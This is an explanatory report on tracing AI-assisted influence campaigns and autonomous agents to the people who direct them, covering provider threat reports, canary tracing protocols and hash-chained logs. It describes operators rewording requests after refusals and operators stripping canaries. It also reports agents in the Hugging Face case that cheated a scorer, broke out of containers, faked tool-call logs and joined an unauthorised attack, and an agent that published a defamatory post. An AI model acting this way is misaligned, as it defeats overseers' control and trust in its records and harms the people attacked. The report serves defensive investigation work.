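A Chinese user gave OpenAI a much more detailed view of the organisation behind a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

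The status report included an unusual Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October, when many of the accounts were created. Unconnected people are unlikely to invent the same odd phrase in the same fortnight, so the posts are a strong match for the report. Another prompt mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI had already found that phrase on a site belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running network that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

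The user's documents described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and thousands of fake accounts. They also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, models that an organisation can download and run itself. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public activity but could not prove or disprove the rest. It did not name the user, the agency or the province. None of the public posts OpenAI found appeared to come from its own models. It learned about the campaign only because the user asked one of those models for help with the paperwork. Operators who run their own models can therefore still expose themselves by using a hosted model for other tasks.

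The same publication describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six X accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached those accounts, but the shared prompt is stronger evidence of a link between them than similar wording would have been.

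The Rybar user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. They may have been sales pitches that nobody accepted, so an uploaded plan doesn't necessarily show that a campaign took place.

Investigators traced two more Chinese cases, from June 2026, to different levels of the chain of command. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, users posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and to edit work reports about building believable personas and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concludes that they probably worked for a private Chinese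 technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI therefore described a contractor and a type of sponsor, but named neither.

In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. It also linked the campaign to X accounts that falsely accused ChatGPT of leaking user data. Those accounts had posted nothing generated by OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on behaviour that any observer of X could see, such as accounts from both groups quoting the same tweet within a few hours.

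### Anthropic's nine influence cases

Anthropic tied seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report to an organisation or government. It published fewer details about individuals and, in the commercial cases, about clients.

| Operation | How far the evidence reached | What Anthropic did not name or establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A probable local coordinator for Politology | The coordinator's name |
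| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Staff and contractors with links to the outlets | Their names |
| Three Iranian propaganda operations | People working for three named state institutions | The people's names |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One user, linked to UAE government officials | The user and the officials |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | The French agency LKM Company | The customers |
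| Fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | The Turkish company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | The customers |
| Campaign aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK | At least four employees of its political front's media outlets | How much the leadership controlled |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | One person in Gaibandha District | Any sponsor |
| Batches of political tweets in Kenya | One user with a marketing persona | The user's real identity and any client |

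Some users practically identified themselves. The Iranians hid their locations with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and their documents carried official branding. Anthropic then checked these statements against public sources. In the Central African case, the research group All Eyes on Wagner provided the first tip, and its reporting independently confirmed who was involved. That reporting helps explain how Anthropic could name Politology with more confidence than OpenAI did in "Dark Clark". Evidence like this matters more now that Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable clue to who is behind an operation.

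The UAE case is harder to judge because readers cannot tell from what Anthropic published whether officials commissioned the campaign or an ambitious intermediary started it. Anthropic has high confidence in the link to government officials. It found that the user funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and that the master file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. But a contractor hoping for work might prepare a very similar file before any official had ordered anything. BBS, for instance, sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic may have private evidence that rules out this explanation in the UAE case.

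### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a complete account record identifies only an account, whose owner may not be the person using it. Software usually accesses a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. The provider logs each request under the key owner's account and bills that account, no matter who sent the request.

The intruders linked to ShinyHunters stole a victim's key by breaking into the victim's software suppliers, then used the key for about three weeks. Anthropic found that they used it to compromise a French retail chain and to keep building an online shop for stolen payment cards. One member of the group also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for secrets developers had left there, so a thief may have many keys to choose from. These examples come from hacking, not influence campaigns, but a stolen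 key would work just as well for generating political comments.

Resellers can also obscure who directed a campaign. A reseller may send many customers' requests through one account, so the provider sees only the reseller. Anthropic also found fraudulent resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model and collected the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up. Anthropic would have no prompts from a campaign operator who used such a service, and a customer whose login the reseller stole could appear to be running someone else's campaign.

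People may also share accounts. If the marketing firm in the invented campaign served ten clients through one model account, the record would lead to the firm, and investigators would have to work out from the content which client wanted which comments. One person may also use many accounts, as did the person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29, so investigators can infer little about the number of people from the number of accounts.

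Investigators can catch some of these mistakes by looking for a sudden change in the record. Suppose a dental software company's key is used to write appointment reminders for a year and then, from a new address and in the middle of the night, to write attacks on election candidates. It is more likely that someone stole the key than that the company began writing the attacks. The check works only if the provider still has the older records, and it fails if the thief used a new account or if the owner's work was similar. Investigators therefore also need evidence from outside the account that points to the same person, such as the public job titles that matched the Iranian users' statements.

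### What the published cases can support

Outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust. Model providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its published cases as notable and novel examples, not typical misuse. Providers publish screenshots, website addresses and account names, but not the full logs that connect a customer to a post. Journalists could therefore confirm that scholars had never worked with the Burke Institute, but not that someone in Russia had generated its posts.

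Providers can also have a stake in what they report. The June 2026 campaigns attacked ChatGPT and the data centres OpenAI needs. That is a reason to want an outside check, though it does not make the findings wrong, and OpenAI did say that the campaigns got little attention. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has called for more transparency and data sharing. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to report threats as routinely as social media companies do. Regular reports would give other investigators more leads, though companies would still decide what to include. Letting independent researchers examine a random sample of attributions, including ones the company decided not to publish, would be a stronger check.

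Careless operators are probably over-represented in these cases. Someone who asks a model only to translate a text or build a website reveals very little, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places such requests in a "gray zone" because they could be innocent. A careful operator can also divide the work among several models so that no provider sees the whole plan. Anthropic named an organisation in seven of nine cases, but that rate is therefore no guide to how often account records would identify more careful operators.

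Operators may learn from refusals to leave less evidence. In the Central African case, a user was scoring employees' articles partly on their politics. When Claude flagged this, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The Malaysian platform's builders negotiated milder wording after Claude refused some of their requests. An investigator who saw only the later prompts might find nothing suspicious.

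An operator's use of AI does not show that AI ran the campaign. The Burke Institute's promoters used ChatGPT for posts and logos, but its articles came from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that in most of the "Dark Clark" activity, OpenAI did not see the users creating campaign content. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

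Records of an autonomous campaign should instead contain requests that software sent whenever a stranger replied. Each request would instruct the model to decide what to do next, and the model's answer would be in a format that software could carry out. The shared agent in the MEK case came closer to this than most, although a committee still approved material.

Account records are also much more useful to the provider than to anyone else. Providers' own staff discovered most of these operations, sometimes with outside help. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan user after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. An investigator who starts with a suspicious account on X cannot see these records, but may be able to get the agent to read a signal that the provider can then search for.

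## Tests that link an observed agent to an account

A canary is a distinctive signal that an investigator puts into text an agent will read. If the agent uses a hosted model, its software sends that text to the provider, which logs the signal under the customer's account. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues built a tracing protocol on this idea and measured how often it finds the right session. The protocol is meant to connect a victim who can see only the agent's behaviour with a provider that can see only the account. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, that connection came about largely by luck.

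Suppose one of the 600 accounts in the invented campaign argues with voters under a newspaper's Facebook posts. An election authority could have someone reply to it. If the agent reads the reply and passes it to its model, the authority can ask the model's provider which customer's session contained the reply.

### How the protocol works

The protocol has four steps:

1. **Inject.** An authorised body works out how to reach the agent. It draws a number of signals, *k*, at random from a longer list, keeps the draw secret, and works the signals into content the agent will read.
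2. **Request.** The body notes when the agent read the content. It then asks each participating provider to search a short window around that time, wide enough to allow for queues and clocks that disagree.
3. **Search.** The provider counts how many of the *k* signals appear in the text that each active session received. A session matches if it contains at least *m* of them.
4. **Return.** The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the candidates on for investigation or legal process.

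Operators don't have to register their agents beforehand, and the authority does not see the unrelated sessions that the provider searches.

The timing is easiest when the agent answers messages, because the authority knows when it sent the marked one. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next, leave marked content there, and set a trigger that records when something opens it. An agent that keeps harassing one person is fairly predictable, much more so than one that picks a new comment thread every hour.

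### Exact strings and patterns of meaning

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as a reference code or a filename, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. Any passage long enough to be unique within the window will work, so investigators might be able to use a reply that a real voter has already written. The provider needs only a text search, and a long random code will almost never match by chance. When the simulated operators did not filter what their agents read, the provider recovered every reference code the researchers had put into conversations and every random identifier in the practice servers' responses.

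Ordinary software can accidentally alter or drop an exact string. A voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may lose one by summarising a page before passing it to its model. Where the code is placed makes a large difference. Codes in a web page's visible text still reached the model more than 60% of the time after an AI system had extracted the page's content, but codes in hidden parts of a page were more easily lost.

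A semantic canary is a pattern in meaning, style or structure, such as an angry tone in a call or a page that reads like a charity's website. It can survive rewording, but the provider needs a trained classifier to recognise it, and many innocent callers also sound angry. The protocol therefore relies on an unusual combination of common patterns. The conversation test used a list of 30 patterns, which allows 142,506 sets of five.

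Requiring only *m* of the *k* signals leaves room for some to get lost. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up study, measured how much this helps in 200 synthetic chats. Software reworded the marked messages, and a keyword detector then looked for the signals:

| Signals planted | Signals required | Chats detected after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 47.5% |
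| 3 | 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 32.0% |

Simple probability explains most of this pattern. If each signal survives independently with probability *p*, two out of two survive with probability *p*². If *p*² is 0.475, *p* is about 0.69. The chance that at least two out of three survive is then 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 77%, and the chance that all three do is about 33%. Both are close to the measured results, so a spare signal helps a lot when the detector often misses one.

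The detector produced no false matches in 200 unmarked chats when it required two signals. A detector with a false-match rate of 1.5% would also produce none about one time in twenty, so the test is too small to show that the rate is close to zero. The study used a much cruder detector than Chocron and colleagues did, so it does not replicate their results.

### The three test settings

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on three kinds of agent.

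- **Conversations.** Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model, generated 200,000 everyday conversations of twelve messages each. The researchers had it rewrite messages on the human side to include the signals, one message at a time. A classifier then looked for them in the internal activity of the model that read the conversation. About 180,000 unmarked conversations served to measure false matches.
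- **Web pages.** The researchers marked pages sampled from 10,000 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The 28 possible signals were mostly types of page, such as a news site or a sports club. About 200,000 other pages served as the unmarked comparison.
- **Cyber agents.** An agent based on another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, tried to break into fifteen practice websites and recover a hidden string from each. The pages it read carried the same types of signal as in the web test. There were only 150 unmarked sessions for comparison.

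The table gives the results when the authority planted five signals. It also shows how far detection fell when the operator interfered with what the agent read, both with and without knowing the list of possible signals. In both cases, the operator did not know which five signals the authority had drawn.

| Setting | Signals required | Detection without interference | Operator does not know the list | Operator knows the list | False matches |
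|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber agents | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Of the three, conversations most resemble an account that argues with voters, and they are also where an informed operator reduced detection the most. Planting more signals helped detection, but with nine in each conversation, an informed operator still reduced it from 100% to 84.7% at one setting.

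Interference also made the agents less useful, which is central to the researchers' case for the protocol. They chose signals that carry information the agent needs, so an operator who removes the signals also removes some of that information. In the nine-signal conversations, the messages lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. The cyber agent solved 17% of its challenges instead of 39% in one set of runs, and 9% instead of 31% in another. These losses were measured in different runs from those in the table, so they don't show how much usefulness the agent would lose for each drop in detection. The results are also noisy. In a third set, of only 28 sessions, the cyber agent did slightly better with interference than without it.

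The argument that evasion makes an agent less useful is probably weaker for influence campaigns. A scammer's agent needs details such as the victim's name or the amount of a payment, but an agent that posts supportive comments can often manage without them. Chocron and colleagues calculate that an informed operator who wanted to rule out a match under a strict conversation setting would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations. Doing so would ruin a customer-service agent, but a propaganda account that ignores most replies may look no different from many real accounts.

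The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. In the web and cyber tests, the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. A detector has more chances to find a pattern in a longer text, whether or not anyone planted it. In the cyber test, the researchers also rejected any marked page on which the detector found none of the planted signals, and they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing the results at several settings.

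### What one match is worth

The provider tests every session in the window, so even a false-match rate of 1.5% can produce many false matches. If 20,000 unrelated sessions are active at the time, the expected number is 20,000 × 0.015, or 300. Chocron and colleagues also report stricter settings, which use more signals and require more of them to match.

| Setting | Signals required | Detection | False-match rate | False matches among 20,000 sessions |
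|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Conversations, strict | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 40 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 2,120 |
| Web pages, strict | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 46 |
| Cyber agents | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 720 |
| Cyber agents, strict | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 360 |

If the authority marked one session, at most one match is correct. A session picked at random from the matches in the first row would be correct about once in 312 tries. The strict conversation setting improves this to about once in 52, but it misses the right session 21% of the time. Ranking the matches should help, since a session with all the signals would rank above one that barely qualifies.

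The number of matches is also almost no help in determining whether the agent uses that provider at all. With 300 false matches expected, the total will commonly vary by about 17 through chance alone, so one true match would not stand out. If the marketing firm used another company's model, this provider would still return about 300 sessions, all of them false matches. Five providers of the same size would return about 1,500 in total.

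The list can still be a useful starting point, which is how Chocron and colleagues present it. A provider's staff could review 300 sessions for every complaint, but not 20,000. They could compare the model's output in each session with the suspicious account's reply. This would immediately rule out a conversation about a dental appointment, while a session that contained the reply almost word for word would be far stronger evidence than the canaries alone.

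### Repeating the test

The authority could also draw a new set of signals, place it in another exchange with the same account, and look for customers who match both times. If false matches in the two rounds are independent, the chance that a customer falsely matches both times is the product of the two false-match rates.

| Conversation test | Chance that the right customer matches every time | Expected false matches among 20,000 |
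|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 300 |
| Two rounds, 3 of 5 | 92.9% | 4.5 |
| Three rounds, 3 of 5 | 89.6% | 0.07 |
| Two rounds, 6 of 9 | 62.4% | 0.08 |

On these assumptions, three rounds of the looser test produce about as few false matches as two rounds of the strict one, and are much better at detecting true matches. A campaign with 600 accounts would give the authority plenty of chances to repeat the looser test.

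The rounds are unlikely to be fully independent, because customers tend to do the same kind of work from one day to the next. A company that handles complaints will have angry callers in both windows. Suppose a tenth of the 20,000 customers produce all the false matches, each with a 15% chance per round. The average rate is still 1.5%, so the first round produces as many false matches as before. But after two rounds 45 innocent customers remain (2,000 × 0.15²), ten times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

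Large customers cause a similar problem. A business with 200 sessions in the window has about a 95% chance of at least one accidental match, and about a 90% chance of one in both rounds. Repeating the test could therefore leave a list full of busy companies and resellers.

The cyber test provides some evidence that signals cluster. An unmarked session set off 6.3 of the 28 detectors on average. If the detectors went off independently, about 1% of unmarked sessions would match four out of five signals, but the measured rate was 3.6%. This suggests that some sessions are more prone to false matches. The comparison is rough because there were only 150 sessions, and it concerns signals within a session, not repeated rounds.

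The provider could check for this by searching the same accounts for sets of signals that nobody planted. Chocron and colleagues ran a comparable control on marked conversations, and the wrong set matched 1.9% of the time when a match required five of nine signals. If an account keeps matching the wrong sets, its match with the right one should count for less.

Repeating the test can also miss the right customer if the operator rotates through many accounts, as the one in Bangladesh did, because two marked exchanges may pass through different accounts. The provider would first have to use payment and connection records to group accounts that seem to belong to one customer.

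### Public threads and cached pages

Chocron and colleagues suggest that platforms could plant canaries in threads that a campaign's fake personas read, but they did not test the protocol on a live influence campaign. Their test conversations were one-to-one, while public threads have many other readers. A voter might ask an AI assistant to summarise the argument under a newspaper's post, and the provider would then find the canaries in the voter's session and could mistakenly link the voter to the campaign. The measured false-match rates do not include this mistake, and even an exact code would not prevent it, because the canaries really are in the session. Planting them in a private message to the suspicious account would be safer, as would checking whether the session also produced the account's next post.

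Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that gave different details to each visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages). One scraper might receive a page saying that Alice came from New York, and another a page saying that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which scrapers had supplied each chatbot. The method worked without any help from the chatbots' makers.

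Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots repeated details that only search engines' scrapers had received, and that some used saved copies of pages. An agent could therefore pick up a canary long after the visit that set off the authority's trigger, when the search window had closed. The researchers' method linked scrapers to chatbots, not to individual customers, so it could not replace a search of the provider's logs.

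Some campaigns would also leave little room for the signals. In the conversation test, the human side had six messages in which to place five or nine signals, but an influence account may read only one short reply. A program that works in fixed batches, like the Bangladeshi one, might never pass a stranger's reply to its model. The protocol is better suited to agents that hold conversations, which are also the agents that most need a model to run them.

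### The provider's part

These tests work only if the provider agrees to search or a court orders it to, and only if the provider still has the data. The conversation detector reads the model's internal activity, which the provider would have to store for at least the length of the search window. If a request arrives weeks later, the provider might have to rely on a text search.

OpenAI (2025) states in its law enforcement policy that it discloses the content of users' conversations only in response to a valid warrant or equivalent, and provides only the data specified. This policy is hard to reconcile with a search that may return 300 people, nearly all of them unrelated to the case.

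Investigators have started from a prompt instead of a name in at least one case. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) describes a US investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material, in which a site administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. Investigators used these to obtain the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls the order a "reverse search" to identify an unknown user from prompts. The suspect was a person, not an AI agent, and had volunteered the text, so the case is closer to a search for an exact string than for a pattern of meaning. Nobody seems to have used planted semantic canaries in a real investigation.

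The protocol cannot trace self-hosted models, and even a successful search reaches only a customer account, not the client who commissioned the comments.

### Tracing without the provider

Investigators can learn about an agent without a provider's help. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to identify a hacking agent's model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its decisions. One decoy offers passwords and access keys but first requires the agent to name its model and write short records justifying the request.

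Agents often give false names. In one decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at least once to be the same outdated version of Claude. But agents that gave their true name nearly always gave it before any other plausible one. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discard known false names and take the first plausible name left, which identified the right model in 89% of runs. When an agent gives no usable name, they compare its writing with samples from known models. The combined method was right at least 90% of the time on two decoys. When the researchers told agents to lie about their identity, the names became unreliable, but comparing the writing still helped.

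The decoy identifies the harness by testing for technical behavior that differs between harnesses. It can leave a request unanswered and measure how long the software waits before timing out. It can also give the agent a password and check whether the agent later tries a shortened version, because some harnesses hide part of a password from the model. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

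Thousands of customers may use the same model and harness, so this method cannot identify an account. It could, however, help investigators decide which provider to ask first in a canary search. It also works on self-hosted models. If the evidence pointed to a model that anyone can download, investigators would know there might be no provider's log to search. The decoys would need different bait for an influence campaign, since an agent that posts about candidates would have little use for stolen passwords.

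Other schemes put the signal into what the agent produces. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark in an agent's sequence of actions, so that a developer can recognise its agent after a reseller has renamed it. The watermark would identify the product but not the person using it. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to work out which agent in a group contributed each part of a finished text when the execution logs are missing. For the invented campaign, this might distinguish the agent that wrote an attack from the one that edited it, but finding out who instructed them would still depend on the logs.

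## Evidence from the agent's own logs

An execution log records an agent's instructions and each step the agent takes. The agent's software keeps this log on the machine where the agent runs. Like a model provider's account record, it can contain every prompt sent to the model. It can also show what happened between prompts, such as who typed a message, which file the software loaded and whether anyone approved a post. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, the log may be the only such record.

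### What a log has to contain

Programmers often keep logs to find faults, so they record actions and errors but not where an instruction came from. A log that shows direction as well as action needs more:

| Entry | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, including old versions | What the operator wanted before the run began, and when that changed |
| Memory files, with the author of each change | Whether a person or the agent wrote a rule that the agent later followed |
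| Each human message, with the login that sent it | Whether someone gave a direct order, and through which login |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, and what it had read just before |
| Handoffs between agents | Where an order started if several agents passed it on |
| Approvals and refusals | Whether a person saw a post before it went out |
| Versions of the model and software | Whether a change in behaviour followed an update |

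The last row covers the software around the model as well as the model's name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes the harness, which carries out the model's decisions and may pause for human approval, from the scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and other services. A change to either can alter what the agent does, even if the model stays the same.

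Each running copy also needs its own identifier. In the invented campaign, 600 copies of one model with similar instructions would write very similar log entries, and without identifiers an investigator could not tell which copy had received an order. The logs should also identify the sender and receiver of each handoff, so that the investigator can trace instructions back from one agent to the next.

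This is easiest in the simplest of the three arrangements Reid and colleagues describe, where one organisation governs all the agents and can impose one log format on them. If the marketing firm's agents ordered pictures from another company's agent, part of the chain would be in a log the firm did not hold.

### Telling an order from a tactic

Suppose police obtain this log from the marketing firm. "Run 214" and "run 377" are two of the 600 agents, and run 001 passes instructions to the rest.

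| Entry | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00 | Instruction file, last edited by user "dk" | Get more replies to comments against Candidate A. Choose your own approach. |
| 2 | 09:10 | Run 214, tool call | Reads 80 replies to its recent comments |
| 3 | 09:12 | Run 214, memory file | Comments about the local journalist get four times as many replies |
| 4 | 09:15 | Run 214, tool call | Posts that the journalist takes bribes; no approval step |
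| 5 | 11:40 | Message from user "dk" to run 001 | The journalist line works. Everyone on it by tonight. |
| 6 | 11:41 | Run 001, handoff to run 377 | Attack the journalist |
| 7 | 11:45 | Run 377, tool call | Posts that the journalist takes bribes |

The posts in entries 4 and 7 could look identical on Facebook but have different origins. Working back from entry 4, the investigator finds a note the agent wrote during run 214 after reading replies, then an instruction file with no mention of the journalist. The agent chose this tactic, although "dk" had told it to choose its own approach and had set no limits. Entry 7 traces back through a handoff to a message in which "dk" ordered the attack.

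An investigator with only run 377's part of the log could trace the attack no further than another agent, and might think the agents had arranged it among themselves. Even the full log identifies "dk" only as a login. The client would appear in it only if someone had pasted the client's brief into the instructions or the client had used the system directly.

### Making later changes detectable

The firm could delete entry 5 before handing over the log. A hash chain makes that kind of change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its chain roughly as follows:

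1. The software numbers each new entry and copies in the hash of the entry before it.
2. It calculates the new entry's own hash from the number, the previous hash and the entry's contents.
3. The operator lodges the latest hash somewhere outside its control.
4. An auditor later recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the result with the outside copy.

If "dk" deleted entry 5, entry 6 would still contain entry 5's hash, and the chain would break there. "dk" could repair it by recalculating all the later hashes, but the last hash would no longer match the copy held outside the firm. Without that copy, the repaired chain would look intact. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that stays within the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. The outside copy can go to a timestamping service, a public transparency log or a blockchain. Entries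 written since the last deposit remain unprotected, so if the firm deposits a hash each midnight, "dk" can rewrite the day's entries until then.

A matching chain proves that nobody altered the entries after the firm lodged the hash, but not that they were true or complete to begin with. For example, "dk" could have given the order by telephone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that signatures do not solve this problem, because an action that was never logged changes neither the signed entries nor the outside hash, so both still pass the check. In an experiment it cites, with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, a hash chain over the log that the harness kept about itself flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a hash-chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its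 goals.

A log is better at disproving a claim of autonomy than at proving one. One authentic message from "dk" is enough to refute the claim that nobody ordered the attack, but a log without such a message, even if every entry is valid, doesn't prove the claim unless independent records cover every channel an order could have come through.

To comply with privacy rules, the aiAuthZ system can erase the contents of old log entries while keeping their hashes, which leaves the chain intact but with little in it. An investigator might still be able to test whether an erased entry matched a known public post, but could not recover an instruction whose wording nobody knew.

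### What OpenAI's records showed about the Hugging Face attack

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 left unusually full internal records. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

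METR reports no human order to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The instructions told each agent to use only that weakness. But the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 700 of them eventually joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

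The written reasoning is good evidence that the agents did not believe they were following an instruction. In the samples METR checked, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Many agents received orders from other agents. One coordinator, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. It gave some orders once the attack had started, but it was not the attack's main coordinator. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour in their reasoning, while 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer. An AI system did this classification, and METR did not have time to check it carefully.

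An investigator who found one of the 600 accounts commanding the others could not assume that its orders came from a person. OpenAI operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though the records show no OpenAI employee directing them to attack.

The agents' messages also show why a name is a poor substitute for an identifier. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

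Even these records had gaps and false entries. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. It tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained faked tool calls. Agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out commands, so the transcript could show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

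The fake entries METR found were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agent reasoning it saw about tampering concerned the automated scorer, not human investigators. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. Some agents could also edit logs inside their own containers, but they correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. That access is a practical reason to keep the main log out of the agent's reach.

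The amount of material was also a problem. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model credits and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the researchers did not notice some of the agents' mistakes for some time. METR also depended on OpenAI for the data, and OpenAI could redact unpublished information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

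### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A smaller case from February 2026 shows how much harder it is to establish whether a person directed an agent without the agent's log. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. A personal attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

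*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the operator's account, which describes very loose supervision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, in an isolated virtual machine. The operator told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to later complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

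The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. A dated record of who wrote each line would have shown whether the agent's combativeness came from the operator or from the agent's own edits.

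Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are the judgements of one person, who was also the target. Some of the evidence comes from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. An earlier instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

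Activity for 59 hours without a break for sleep is strong evidence of automation. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have sent the agent one short message during the first eight hours. The SOUL.md file does not settle whether the operator ordered the attack either. A largely matching copy appeared on the agent's blog, but the operator could post there, so the two copies are not independent.

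Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator later deleted the virtual machine and server. This presumably also deleted any record of the messages on those machines. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so each provider would have had only part of the record.

### Moltbook and the rhythm of posting

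Researchers who studied Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, also had to work without execution logs. Its agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity, and observers wanted to know whether people had directed them to do this. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out from the timing of the agents' posts.

OpenClaw, which ran the agents, wakes each one at set intervals to check the site, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it would make those intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

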